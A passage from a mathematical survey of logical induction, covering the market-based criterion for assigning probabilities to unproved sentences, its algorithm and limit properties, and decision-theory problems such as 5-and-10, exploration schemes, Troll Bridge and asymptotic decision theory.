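is bounded below but not above. A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

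For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 0.5 forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader's worst plausible position is a loss of 4.5, on day 9. From day 10, each share is worth 1 in every plausible world. By day 110 the trader is 55 ahead, and it gains another 0.5 every day after that, so it exploits the market.

A trader can also profit from sentences that the theory never settles. Suppose "φ or ψ" is a theorem, but the theory proves neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys 10 shares in φ at 0.2 and 10 in ψ at 0.3, for a total of 5. Once the deductive process proves "φ or ψ", every plausible world makes at least one of them true, so the shares are worth at least 10 in every such world. A trader could exploit a market that kept offering these prices, even though neither share ever pays out. The criterion therefore also constrains the prices of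 undecidable sentences.

### Finding the prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every deductive process has a computable logical inductor, and give an algorithm for it. The algorithm simulates traders, merges them into a single firm, and sets each day's prices so that the firm gains almost nothing.

The algorithm first needs a list of all efficiently computable traders. No program can always tell whether another program runs in polynomial time, so the algorithm lists every pair of a program M and a polynomial f, and treats each pair as a trader. On day n, it runs M for at most f(n) steps. If M produces a valid set of orders in that time, the trader places them. Otherwise, the trader does nothing that day. The list therefore contains every efficiently computable trader and no others.

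Some of these traders would lose without limit, so the algorithm caps their budgets. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of 1, 2, 3 and so on. Whenever an order could take a copy's total losses past its budget b in some plausible world, the algorithm scales the order down until it can't. A copy may still bet its winnings. A trader that exploits the market has bounded losses, so the cap never affects its copies with large enough b.

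The algorithm then adds all the copies together. The copy of trader k with budget b trades at a scale of 2^(−k−b), and trader k starts on day k, so the firm's orders on any day can be computed in finite time. The most the firm can lose is the sum of b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b, which is 2. If any efficient trader exploits the market, the firm does too, because it receives a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited gains and all its other traders together can lose at most 2.

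The last step is to find today's prices. This looks circular, because the firm's orders depend on the prices and the algorithm has to choose the prices in light of those orders. For example, the firm might buy 0.35 − 0.5p shares of a single sentence at price p, where a negative number means a sale. One rule is to add this number to the price, keeping the result between 0 and 1. At 0.5 the firm would buy 0.1 shares, so the rule moves the price to 0.6. At 0.9 it would sell 0.1 shares, so the rule moves the price to 0.8. At 0.7 the firm wouldn't trade, so the rule leaves the price unchanged.

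With many sentences, the rule adjusts all the prices at once, and the firm's orders for one sentence may depend on the prices of others. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that any continuous rule that turns each list of prices between 0 and 1 into another such list leaves at least one list unchanged. Traders' orders have to be continuous so that the theorem applies. At those unchanged prices, the firm either doesn't trade a given sentence, buys it at a price of 1, or sells it at a price of 0, and none of these can make a profit in any world.

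The exact fixed point may involve irrational numbers, so the algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds one at which the firm gains at most 2^−n on day n in any world. The firm's gains over all days then add up to less than 1, so it does not exploit the market. The firm would exploit the market if any efficient trader did, so no efficient trader does.

### How a pattern gets into the prices

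Suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but the theory can't prove this general claim. Let φₙ be the claim that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n. Each φₙ is a theorem, because running the program on input n proves it. In this simplified market, traders bet on φₙ on day n, and the deductive process proves it overnight.

Two traders have 10 units of money between them. One has noticed the pattern, starts with 1 unit, and puts all its money on φₙ every day. The other starts with 9 and always splits its money equally between φₙ and its negation, as if the two were equally likely. Their orders cancel when the price of φₙ equals the share of the total money that is on φₙ. On day 1, that price is (1 + 4.5)/10, or 0.55. The pattern trader's 1 unit buys 1/0.55 shares, which are worth about 1.82 units once φₙ is proved. Each day, the pattern trader's money doubles relative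 to the other trader's.

| Day | Pattern trader's money | Price of φₙ | Day's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 3.08 | 0.65 | 1.63 |
| 5 | 6.40 | 0.82 | 1.40 |
| 8 | 9.34 | 0.97 | 0.32 |
| 11 | 9.91 | 0.996 | 0.04 |

The pattern trader's daily profits rise at first because it has more to bet, then fall because the price leaves less to gain. Its total profit can never exceed 9, because all of it comes from the other trader. By day 11, the market gives φₙ a probability above 99% before anyone has proved it. If the pattern had been false, the pattern trader would have lost everything at the first exception, while a more cautious trader would have kept some money.

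The full algorithm has a trader for every pattern that a polynomial-time program can detect, and most of these traders are useless. The budget caps stop them from keeping a price wrong forever, because traders that keep betting against a true pattern run out of money. This takes longer when proofs arrive late, because money stays tied up in unsettled bets.

### Convergence and coherence in the limit

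The theorems hold for every logical inductor, whether or not it comes from this algorithm. They assume a consistent theory and a deductive process that eventually rules out exactly the worlds that contradict the theory.

For every sentence φ, the price Pₙ(φ) converges to a limit P∞(φ) as n grows. If the price kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could exploit the market by buying a share each time it was low and selling it each time it was high, making at least 0.2 per round. The trader would have to own no more than one share at a time. If its purchases kept growing, say from 10 shares to 100 to 1,000, its possible losses would have no limit, and its profits wouldn't count as exploitation.

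This result applies to any deductive process, whatever the order in which it outputs theorems, so it rules out the endless swings that correct proofs can cause in an agent that conditions on them. A logical inductor's price for φ can move between 0.01 and 0.99 only finitely many times, although there is no general bound on the number of moves.

The limiting prices are also coherent. If the theory proves φ, then P∞(φ) = 1, and if it refutes φ, then P∞(φ) = 0. If it proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P∞(φ or ψ) = P∞(φ) + P∞(ψ). A trader could profit from any lasting violation. If the price of "φ or ψ" settled 0.05 below the sum of the other two, the trader could buy a share in "φ or ψ" each day and sell one each in φ and ψ. Once the deductive process has ruled out both being true, the payoffs cancel in every plausible world, so the trader would gain about 0.05 a day. No coherent assignment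 over arithmetic is computable, so the limiting prices aren't either, but a program can compute the prices for each day.

For a sentence that the theory neither proves nor refutes, the limiting price lies strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose its price fell towards 0. A trader with 1 unit of money could spend 1/2 on a share when the price drops below 1/2, then 1/4 on another when it drops below 1/4, and so on. The trader never spends more than 1, but the number of shares it holds grows without bound. Because the theory doesn't refute the sentence, there is always a plausible world in which all the shares pay out, so the trader exploits the market.

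Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that if the theory doesn't refute φ, then P∞(φ) is at least C × 2^−κ(φ). Here κ(φ) is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs φ, and C is a positive constant that doesn't depend on φ. This bound resembles the minimum of 2^−ℓ that participants in the 2013 workshop wanted for sentences of length ℓ, except that a long sentence with a short description gets a higher minimum.

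Demski's approximations are also coherent in the limit, and Garrabrant and colleagues don't regard limit coherence as their main achievement. Even a reasoner that gives every sentence probability 0 until it sees a proof ends up giving probability 1 to exactly the theorems. But a probability is useful before a proof is found, when this reasoner still gives the sentence 0.

### Learning provable patterns before the proofs

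Suppose φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ … is a sequence of theorems, and a program can write down φₙ in time polynomial in n. Then

Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 as n → ∞.

Likewise, if every sentence in such a sequence is refutable, Pₙ(φₙ) → 0. The proofs can be arbitrarily long. Even if the shortest proof of φ₁₀₀ doesn't appear until day 10¹⁰⁰, the theorem still concerns the price of φ₁₀₀ on day 100. If the sentences are provable, then for any level below 1, such as 0.99, each φₙ has a price above that level on day n from some day onwards, but the theorem doesn't specify that day.

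The proof follows the same plan as before. If Pₙ(φₙ) fell below 0.99 on infinitely many days, a trader could buy one share of φₙ on such a day, wait until φₙ was proved, and then repeat. It would risk at most one share at a time and gain at least 0.01 each round, however long the rounds took.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the relationship between the mathematicians Srinivasa Ramanujan and G. H. Hardy. Ramanujan produced striking formulas, often without proofs, and Hardy tried to prove them. After enough of the formulas have turned out to be correct, someone in Hardy's position has good reason to trust the next one, even if he is far from being able to prove it.

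Pairing the n-th sentence with the n-th day is somewhat arbitrary. If a program can list the theorems efficiently, it can also list every second one, or those at positions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. The result applies to these lists too, so the price on day n of the sentence at position n² also approaches 1 as n grows.

Many mathematical claims follow no such simple pattern but are still related to one another. Suppose that for every n the theory proves that exactly one of k sentences is true, and that a program can write the sentences down efficiently. Then the sum of their prices on day n approaches 1, even if nobody can tell which of them is true. If exactly three out of seven are true, the sum approaches 3. More generally, a logical inductor's prices satisfy, in the limit, any linear inequality that holds between the truth values of such sentences, if the coefficients stay bounded and a program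 can write the inequalities down efficiently. The prices on any given day are still incoherent, but efficient traders have less and less to gain from the incoherence they can find.

### Digits that nobody can predict

In the running example, the agent must assign a probability to the claim that the 2^t-th binary digit of π is 1. Some of these claims are theorems and others are refutable, with no known pattern, so the results on provable patterns don't help. The appropriate probability depends on how often the claims are true and whether anything distinguishes the true ones.

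Garrabrant and colleagues make this precise using weightings. A weighting gives each day a weight wₙ between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to infinity. If they are all 0 or 1, the weighting simply picks out an endless series of days. An efficient program must be able to write down a formula for each weight, and the formula may depend continuously on the market's prices so far. Let vₙ be 1 if φₙ is a theorem and 0 if it is refutable. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every such weighting,

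(w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ)/(w₁ + … + wₙ) → p.

In other words, no efficient way of choosing days finds a set on which the sentences are true more or less often than p. The theorem is that if the theory settles every φₙ, a program can write the sentences down efficiently and the sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p, then

Pₙ(φₙ) → p.

To see why, suppose that p is 0.5 but the price exceeds 0.6 on infinitely many days. A trader can sell shares on those days. The days themselves form a weighting (after some smoothing to keep it continuous), so only half of the sentences on them are true. The trader therefore receives more than 0.6 for each share and pays out 0.5 on average. It has to keep its bets small enough that an unlucky run can't cause unlimited losses.

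The paper's example is the claim, on day n, that the Ack(n, n)-th decimal digit of π is a 7. Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows far faster than any exponential. If these digits are pseudorandom in the required sense, the price on day n approaches 0.1. The price of each individual claim later goes to 0 or 1, once the market has settled that digit. On the same assumption, the day-t price for the 2^t-th binary digit in the running example approaches 0.5. The assumption is strong because a weighting can use the market's own prices, so the digits must be unpredictable even given the market's prices for every other sentence.

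The priors in the previous section lacked this. If 90% of the digits in some other series are ones and the rest of the pattern is pseudorandom, the price on day n approaches 0.9, whereas Eisenstat's prior would stay near 0.5.

A logical inductor can give the right probability and still have a poor record. Suppose a list begins with one sentence about the parity of a remote digit of π, followed by 10 sentences about the parity of a second digit, then 100 about a third, and so on. The sentences in each group are either all true or all false, and the tenth group contains a billion of them. Someone who can't predict the digits should give each sentence probability 0.5. If the tenth group is true, a billion consecutive sentences given probability 0.5 will all be true. The overall frequency of truth never settles, so the sequence isn't pseudorandom by the definition above.

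Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a second version with a less demanding test, which uses only weightings that spread their weight thinly. In effect, these weightings include a new sentence only after there has been time to settle the last one, so they can't count one digit a billion times. If the parities of the digits are pseudorandom by this test, the price on day n approaches 0.5 for these sentences too.

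### Programs that never halt

No program can decide in every case whether another program halts, but a logical inductor can still learn a good deal about halting. Suppose an efficient procedure produces a sequence of programs mₙ and inputs xₙ.

- If every mₙ halts on xₙ, then Pₙ("mₙ halts on xₙ") → 1, however long the programs run.
- If the theory proves for every n that mₙ never halts on xₙ, then Pₙ("mₙ halts on xₙ") → 0.
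- If no mₙ halts on xₙ, whether or not the theory can prove it, then Pₙ("mₙ halts on xₙ within f(n) steps") → 0 for every computable function f.

Any one of these is easy to satisfy on its own. For example, a reasoner that always expects programs to halt satisfies the first. A logical inductor satisfies all three. This doesn't contradict Turing's theorem, because the results guarantee only that errors tend to zero along a sequence of the right kind, and they don't provide a way to check a particular program.

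If a program runs forever but the theory can't prove that it does, the limiting probability that it halts is above 0. Similarly, a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic assigns a limiting probability below 1 to the consistency of Peano arithmetic. Yet for any computable f, its day-n probability that no proof of a contradiction in Peano arithmetic has f(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1 as n grows. Gaifman's condition would require the limiting probability of consistency to be 1 as well, but no computable market with a coherent limit can satisfy that condition.

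Turing's proof uses a program that does the opposite of what a supposed halting test predicts. A similar construction works for market prices. Let χₙ be the sentence "the price of χₙ on day n is below 0.8". If the price that day is below 0.8, χₙ is true and traders should buy it; if the price is 0.8 or more, χₙ is false and they should sell. A trader that could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 0.8 would profit at every price, but no trader can do this because orders must vary continuously with price. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of χₙ on day n approaches 0.8 as n grows. It ends up so close that efficient traders can't reliably tell which side of 0.8 it is on.

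### Learning without observation

The algorithm's only input is the deductive process, which is also a program, so anyone who has both programs could in principle compute the prices for day 1,000,000 today. The prices still improve from day to day, because each proof settles some bets and moves money to the traders that bet correctly.

For an agent that conditions on proofs, a thousand proved cases may have no bearing on the next one. In a market, a trader that bet correctly on those cases has more money to bet on the next, so it has more influence on the price. Proofs therefore provide evidence about how well methods of prediction work, as well as about the sentences they prove.

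One can still define the conditional probability Pₙ(φ given ψ) as Pₙ(φ and ψ)/Pₙ(ψ), as usual, but capped at 1. Without the cap, early prices of 0.12 for "φ and ψ" and 0.01 for ψ would give φ a conditional probability of 1,200%. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the conditional prices form a logical inductor for the theory with ψ as an extra axiom. So conditioning is a way to add an assumption, though the market doesn't ordinarily update its prices this way. Garrabrant and colleagues also show that, roughly speaking, a logical inductor's current prices come to match its expectations of its later prices.

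### Running time and standing

*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, presents logical induction as "one answer" to the question of how to assign something like probabilities to unproved statements. Levine raises it when discussing programs that read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate, since such a program may need a degree of confidence about what the other will do before it can prove anything. He restates the criterion and describes it as a precise way for an agent with limited computing power to adjust its confidence while proofs are still coming in.

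Garrabrant and colleagues call logical induction a partial solution and their algorithm "ultimately impractical". The algorithm finds prices by brute force, trying one list of fractions after another. To cap a trader's budget, it also considers every plausible way of labelling the sentences the trader has dealt in as true or false. For 50 unrelated sentences, that is 2^50 cases, or about 10^15. The paper doesn't give an overall running time, because it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and fractions. Limiting traders to n² steps instead of any polynomial would make the algorithm faster, but the algorithm would then miss patterns that take longer to find.

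The guarantees on convergence speed are also weak. Most of the theorems describe the limit as n goes to infinity, and the known bounds on how quickly prices converge are poor. No computable function bounds how long the price of every theorem takes to get close to 1. Prices can also be completely wrong on any finite number of days. For example, the market would still be a logical inductor if every price on day 23 were set to 0. A faster-converging market would probably need more computing time per day, but the paper leaves the exact trade-off open.

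It is also hard to see why the algorithm assigns a particular probability to a sentence. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter presentation of the theory, concede that the algorithm's method of updating probabilities is not very transparent and that a more principled account may be possible. Each probability is a price that combines the orders of a very large number of traders, and no step in the calculation corresponds to weighing a reason for or against the sentence.

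Logical induction also doesn't answer Savage's question about the effort that thinking takes, because the algorithm divides its computation among whatever sentences its traders bet on, whether or not they matter for a decision.

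## Acting on a logical inductor's prices

A logical inductor produces probabilities but doesn't choose actions. The natural way to build an agent on top of one is to have the agent take, each day, the action with the highest expected payoff conditional on taking it. Since the agent is a deterministic program, "the agent takes action a on day n" is a mathematical sentence, so the market has a price for it. Let Aₙ be the day's action, Uₙ its payoff, and Eₙ the market's expectation. To compare actions, the agent computes Eₙ(Uₙ given Aₙ = a) for each action a by summing the possible payoffs, each weighted by its conditional price.

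To follow this rule well, the agent needs good conditional prices for actions it doesn't take. The theorems about logical inductors don't guarantee that these prices will be good.

### The 5-and-10 problem

Scott Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, a blog post from May 2017 or earlier, shows the rule failing at a trivial choice. On each day n, the agent takes Aₙ, which is either 5 or 10, and its payoff is Uₙ = Aₙ/10, scaled to stay between 0 and 1. The agent takes 5 if Eₙ(Uₙ given Aₙ = 5) is greater than Eₙ(Uₙ given Aₙ = 10), and otherwise takes 10. With at least one logical inductor, the agent ends up always taking 5, so we can't prove in general that it ends up always taking 10.

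The failure depends on how conditional bets work. Suppose a trader wants to bet, at a conditional price of p, that the payoff will be 1 if the agent takes 10. It buys one share in "Uₙ = 1 and Aₙ = 10" and sells p shares in "Aₙ = 10". Together, the two orders cost nothing. If the agent takes 10, the trader gains 1 − p when the payoff is 1 and loses p otherwise. If the agent takes 5, both sentences are false and the bet is void.

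Suppose that one trader starts with most of the money in the market. Every day it bets heavily that 5 will pay 0.5 and that 10 will pay nothing. The bet on 5 is accurate. The bet on 10 is wrong, but it pushes the conditional expected payoff of 10 down to about 0, so the agent takes 5 and the bet on 10 is void. The rich trader has lost nothing and can do the same the next day. Other traders don't have enough money to move the price, and they can't profit from the error because their own bets on 10 are void too. The market therefore still counts as a logical inductor. This version assumes that the action and payoff are known before the next day's trading. If they become known later, the rich trader can do the same thing on days spaced further apart.

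A logical inductor can price an implication accurately and still give a badly wrong conditional probability. "If Aₙ = 10, then Uₙ = 1" is an easy theorem, so its price has to approach 1. But an implication is also true whenever its first part is false, so its price can be high just because the action is unlikely. Suppose the price of "Aₙ = 10" is 0.001 and the price of "Aₙ = 10 and Uₙ = 1" is 0.00001. The implication then has a price of about 0.999, while the conditional probability of a payoff of 1 given Aₙ = 10 is only 0.00001/0.001, or 1%. A logical inductor's errors shrink in absolute terms, but dividing by the price of a rare action can turn a tiny error into a large one.

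A comment on Garrabrant's post points out that one can fix this case by making the market obey propositional logic every day and assign probability 1 to everything already proved. The conditional probability would then be exactly 1. But the example is meant to represent harder problems, in which the agent lacks the computing power to prove each action's payoff and must extrapolate from earlier cases.

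In the running example, the agent doesn't need conditional prices. The digit of π is the same whether or not the agent bets on it, and the deductive process will settle it either way, so the agent can compare the unconditional price of "the digit is 1" with 0.6. This works because the problem gives a separate formula for what each option pays. But in general, the world's program contains the agent's program and determines a single course of events, and nothing in it is marked as the result of the action the agent didn't take. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), an informal survey of such difficulties, contrasts this situation with the traditional one, in which an agent is outside its environment and has a known functional relationship to it.

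### The same error in agents that act on proofs

The problem can also arise without probabilities. The agent in *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* searches for a proof that taking $5 is better than taking $10. It takes the $5 if it finds one and the $10 otherwise. Let C be the claim "if the agent takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets nothing", and suppose the agent treats a proof of C as a proof that $5 is better.

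Suppose C has a proof short enough for the agent to find. Then the agent takes $5 and gets $5, which makes the first half of C true. It doesn't take $10, so the second half is also true, because its condition is false. We can formalize this argument in Peano arithmetic, which therefore proves "if C has such a proof, then C is true". By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves this kind of statement about a sentence also proves the sentence. C is therefore provable, and an agent that searches for long enough finds the proof and takes the $5.

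The proof is valid and the theory is consistent. The agent makes C true by acting on it. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, and constructs an agent that checks a proof from a separate program and acts on it if it is valid. A malicious program can make this agent choose badly using only valid proofs.

Agents that act on proofs have a standard remedy, the "chicken rule". The agent first looks for a proof that it won't take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action. A consistent theory then can't prove that the agent won't take the $10, since the agent would take it and make the theorem false, so the rule is never triggered.

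In a market, the threat alone isn't enough. One reader of Garrabrant's post suggested giving money to new traders who would keep the price of every action above some minimum. Another replied that the rich trader's conditional bets would still be void on every day the agent took 5. The trader loses money only if the agent takes 10 from time to time.

### Exploring without dice

Garrabrant therefore considers exploration, in which the agent sometimes takes an action that looks worse in order to learn what it yields. An agent with a source of random numbers could explore on a small share ε of days, such as 1%. An isolated deterministic agent has no such source, but it can use its own market to make itself unpredictable. On day n, it:

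- takes 5 if the price of "Aₙ = 5" is below ε;
- takes 10 if the price of "Aₙ = 10" is below ε;
- otherwise takes whichever action has the higher conditional expected payoff.

When 5 has the higher conditional expected payoff, the agent takes 10 only if the price of "Aₙ = 10" is below ε. That sentence therefore behaves like χₙ, which is true exactly when its own price is below 0.8. The price of "Aₙ = 10" approaches ε, and efficient traders can't tell on which days the agent will explore.

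The rich trader's error now loses it money each time the agent takes 10. Suppose the trader starts with 1,000 units of money and loses 10 units each time. With ε at 0.01, the agent takes 10 about once every 100 days, so the trader runs out of money after about 10,000 days. The conditional expected payoff of taking 10 then rises towards 1, and the agent starts taking 10 by choice. From then on, it explores by taking 5 about 1% of the time, which lowers its payoff by an average of 0.005 a day.

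The guarantee is slightly weaker than this story suggests. Garrabrant claims that the lower density of taking 5 is at most ε. Lower density is the lowest level to which the share of 5s in the first T days keeps returning as T grows. The average payoff is 1 minus half that share, so when ε is 0.01 it keeps returning to about 0.995 or more, but the bound allows it to drop lower in between. Unpredictable choices can come in long runs if the results arrive late, because the market can't adjust its prices until some of them arrive.

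### Exploring less and less

With a fixed ε, the agent never gets closer to optimal play. *Density Zero Exploration*, an August 2017 post on an idea of Garrabrant's, is about whether the share of exploratory days can fall to zero while the agent still explores enough to bankrupt any trader that keeps betting against a good action.

Exploring on day n with probability 2^−n is too little. The probabilities add up to 1, so the agent can expect to explore only about once in total, and a rich enough trader can afford the loss. The trader can also prevent exploration by buying enough shares to keep the price of "Aₙ = 10" just above the day's threshold. The agent then takes 5, and the trader loses roughly the threshold on each share. A trader that buys one share every day eventually runs out of money if the threshold stays at 0.01, but loses only about 1 unit in total if the threshold on day n is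 2^−n.

Exploring with probability 1/n on day n can still fail, even though the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit while its terms go to zero. A trader could bet against the good action only on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The exploration probabilities on those days are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 …, which again add up to 1. The agent could then choose wrongly on all of those days, which may matter more than the others.

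The solution in *Density Zero Exploration* is to explore enough on every endless series of days that an efficient program can pick out. Traders can't single out any other series, because they are efficient programs themselves. The agent assigns each such series X a positive weight p(X), with the weights adding up to 1. On the k-th day of X, it explores with probability at least p(X)/k. The total probability on day n is

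Σ p(X)·Xₙ,

where the sum runs over every series X, and Xₙ is 1/k if day n is the k-th day of X and 0 if X doesn't include day n. If the powers of 2 have a weight of 0.01, the agent explores on day 1,048,576, the twentieth in that series, with a probability of at least 0.0005. Under the 1/n rule, the probability would be about one in a million. Over the whole series, the probabilities add up to at least 0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which has no limit. Yet the total for a single day still goes to zero as n grows, because each series contributes less and less, and all but finitely many of them have a negligible combined weight.

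### When news of exploration arrives late

Since the agent generates its exploration from market prices, one has to prove that it explores infinitely often. The obvious argument is that if it stopped, a trader could sell shares in "the agent explores on day n" for about 1/n each and keep all the money, making an unlimited profit over time.

*A Difficulty With Density-Zero Exploration*, from March 2018, finds a gap in this argument when bets on whether the agent explored take a long time to settle. If the trader sells a share every day without waiting, its unsettled bets pile up and its possible losses have no limit, so its profits don't count as exploitation. If it waits for each bet to settle, it may trade too rarely for its profits to grow without limit. For example, suppose a bet made on day n settles only on day 2^n. A trader that waits could sell on days 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536 and so on,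 earning 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …, or about 1.81 in total.

According to an update to the post, the difficulty mostly disappears if there is an easily computed sequence of days in which news of each day arrives by roughly the time of the next. In the example, the days 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536 … are such a sequence. The scheme with weights gives this sequence its own exploration probabilities, which fall as 1/k rather than 1/n, so a patient trader's profits are unlimited after all. The author then marked the post as deprecated, calling it correct but not very relevant.

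Neither version of exploration is safe if some action does permanent harm (a trap), because an agent that takes every action infinitely often will eventually take that one. *Musings on Exploration*, a polemical post from April 2018, therefore argues that an agent should explore only when it expects the information to be worth more than what it gives up by exploring and doesn't expect the action to be a trap. The post predicts that an agent with built-in exploration would rewrite itself to remove the exploration. It adds that one can't properly analyse traps in the usual logical-inductor setting, because each day there has a separate payoff and no action affects the payoffs available on later days.

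A comment on the post partly defends exploration, arguing that an agent can learn by simulating simpler versions of itself that explore, so it need not take every risk in its own lifetime. Exploration could then also help with a choice that the agent faces only once. The post's author replies that the standard rule still makes the agent explore infinitely often, whatever it has learned from simulations.

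### Being predicted

Garrabrant considers the losses from bad actions the obvious objection to exploration, and sees a deeper one in why the agent takes an action. It may take 10 because 10 has the higher expected payoff, or because the exploration rule applied. The two cases can differ in other ways, such as how long the agent takes to decide and, most importantly, how predictable the action is. If the payoff depends on a prediction, what the agent learns by exploring may be wrong for its ordinary choices.

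His example changes only the payoff in the 5-and-10 problem:

Uₙ = (Aₙ + 100 × Pₙ(Aₙ = 5))/1000.

The agent now gets the number it takes plus a much larger bonus for being predicted to take 5. This resembles Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a large sum in a closed box only if it predicted that the agent would leave a smaller sum on the table. Here the predictor is the agent's own market, so it knows no more than the agent does. With ε at 0.01, and leaving out the division by 1000, the payoffs are:

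| The agent usually takes | Price of "Aₙ = 5" | Payoff from taking 5 | Payoff from taking 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.99 | 104 | 109 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 6 | 11 |

Suppose the agent starts out taking 5 and earning 104. About once in 100 days it explores by taking 10. The market can't predict which days these will be, so the price of "Aₙ = 5" stays at 0.99 and the agent earns 109 on those days. It learns that taking 10 earns 5 more, and switches to 10. The market then learns to predict 10, and the bonus falls from 99 to 1. The agent now earns 11 on most days. When it explores by taking 5 it earns only 6, so it has no reason to switch back.

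On any given day, the price is already fixed and taking 10 adds 5 to the payoff, so some decision theorists would say the agent is choosing correctly. But an agent that reliably took 5 would earn over nine times as much. Exploration can't reveal this, because it only shows what happens when the agent takes an action unexpectedly. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues prove a similar result in reinforcement learning, where programs learn the value of actions from rewards. A program that chooses by learned values can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning one whose actions are best given that the program follows it. Always taking 5 isn't ratifiable, because an agent that everyone expects to take 5 does better by taking 10.

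The same thing happens in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose the agent plays against a program of similar power that tries to copy its move. If the agent usually cooperates, the opponent fails to predict its exploratory defections and cooperates, so those defections score well. The agent learns to defect, the opponent learns to predict this, and both end up defecting.

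In the Troll Bridge problem, the agent gets 0.5 for staying on its side of a bridge and 1 for crossing safely. If it crosses because of its exploration rule, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. If the agent starts out too pessimistic about crossing, it crosses only to explore, gets 0 every time, and never learns that an ordinary crossing would be safe. *Musings on Exploration* calls this an unfair test, since one can design a similar troll for nearly any method of exploration. It compares the troll to an environment that sabotages randomised experiments, where nobody should expect to learn what causes what.

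Others still argue that an agent should choose actions using its expectations conditional on each action. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* argues that a bookmaker can Dutch-book any agent whose estimates of what an action would bring about differ from these conditional expectations. But the post considers Troll Bridge a real problem for agents that follow this rule, and looks for ways to keep the two kinds of estimate equal while still distinguishing between them.

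### A separate price list for each action

In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen avoids dividing by the price of a rare action. His scheme covers agents that choose a single action and receive no observations. Each trader takes a possible action as input and outputs the bets it would make if the agent took that action. The scheme builds a separate list of prices for each action. The agent uses each list to calculate the expected payoff of the corresponding action, then takes the action with the highest expected payoff.

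On day n, the agent recomputes what its earlier versions did and what the traders bet at the time to decide how much money each trader has. It scores the traders only on their bets for the actions those versions took. The prices for the chosen actions therefore form a logical inductor, relative to traders that know which actions the agent takes.

Nothing similar holds for the other lists. In the 5-and-10 problem, a rich trader can bet that the payoff is 0.5 for input 5 and 0 for input 10. If the agent takes 5, only the first bet counts, and it is correct. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that the scheme probably has this weakness and offers the scheme as a natural baseline. Oesterheld and colleagues address the weakness by requiring their agent to test a hypothesis that promises a higher reward before the agent may keep rejecting that hypothesis.

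### Letting an early market explore

*Predictable Exploration*, from October 2017, tries to let the agent learn what happens when others can predict its action. If the agent explored on a predictable schedule, its own market could also predict the next action, and the conditional prices of the other actions would be unreliable again. The post suggests that the agent decide using the market's prices from a much earlier day. The early market can't predict the agent's exploration, but anyone who has been computing for longer can.

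This would solve Garrabrant's example if the early market were far enough behind. Suppose that on day 1,000,000 the agent acts on the prices of day 1,000. By then, the market has had time to compute what the agent will do with those old prices. When the agent explores by taking 5, the price of "Aₙ = 5" is close to 1 and the agent earns about 105. When it takes 10, that price is close to 0 and it earns about 10. An early market that learns from enough such cases will favour 5.

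The drawback is that the agent ignores everything it has worked out since day 1,000. The post therefore has the early market choose a policy for using the later prices. In the running example, a suitable policy would be to bet on the digit if its price on day 1,000,000 is above 0.6. The early market also explores among policies, so the agent can learn what happens when others see it following one. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent might try cooperating with a probability slightly higher than its estimate of the probability that the other player cooperates. An opponent who sees this has a reason to cooperate, and the agent could learn that the policy improves its outcome.

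The post raises several problems with this. Agents that maximise conditional expected payoff would still defect against such a policy, and a shrewd opponent might cooperate only with an even more generous one. There are also far too many policies for an early market to evaluate, so someone has to choose a small set. Most importantly, nobody knows how early the market should be. If it is too early, its choice of policy may be foolish, and if it is too late, other agents can't predict what it will do. The post says that the agent should decide at the earliest stage at which it can do so sensibly, but doesn't define "sensibly".

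### Asymptotic decision theory

Asymptotic decision theory, a proposal from late 2016, does not use exploration. The agent has a finite list of embedders, which are hypotheses about how its payoff depends on what it does. Each embedder is a procedure that takes an action, or a whole rule for acting, and returns a payoff. The deductive process can work out what an embedder returns even for an action the agent never takes, so traders' bets about that payoff get settled.

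Each day, the agent goes through three steps:

1. It feeds its own program into each embedder and compares the expected result with the payoff it expects in reality. It discards any embedder for which the two differ by more than a small margin, which shrinks over time.
2. For each remaining embedder, it finds the action with the highest expected payoff.
3. It picks the embedder with the highest of these payoffs and takes the corresponding action.

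In the 5-and-10 problem, one embedder might correctly return 0.5 for taking 5 and 1 for taking 10, while another returns 0.5 for 5 and 0 for 10. If the agent has been taking 5, both match reality so far and pass the first step. The agent then follows the true embedder, because its highest value is 1 and the false one's is 0.5, and takes 10. This optimism protects the agent from false pessimism. If an embedder is too optimistic, the agent follows it, gets less than it returned, and discards it.

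The theory also handles Garrabrant's Newcomb-like example if the agent learns to use the true embedder. This embedder feeds a policy into the whole problem, so "always take 5" changes the market's prediction as well as the action. It therefore returns 105 for "always take 5" and 10 for "always take 10", and the agent settles on 5. The agent still fails if it has already computed a fact that isn't available to the predictor, which is Garrabrant's second obstacle.

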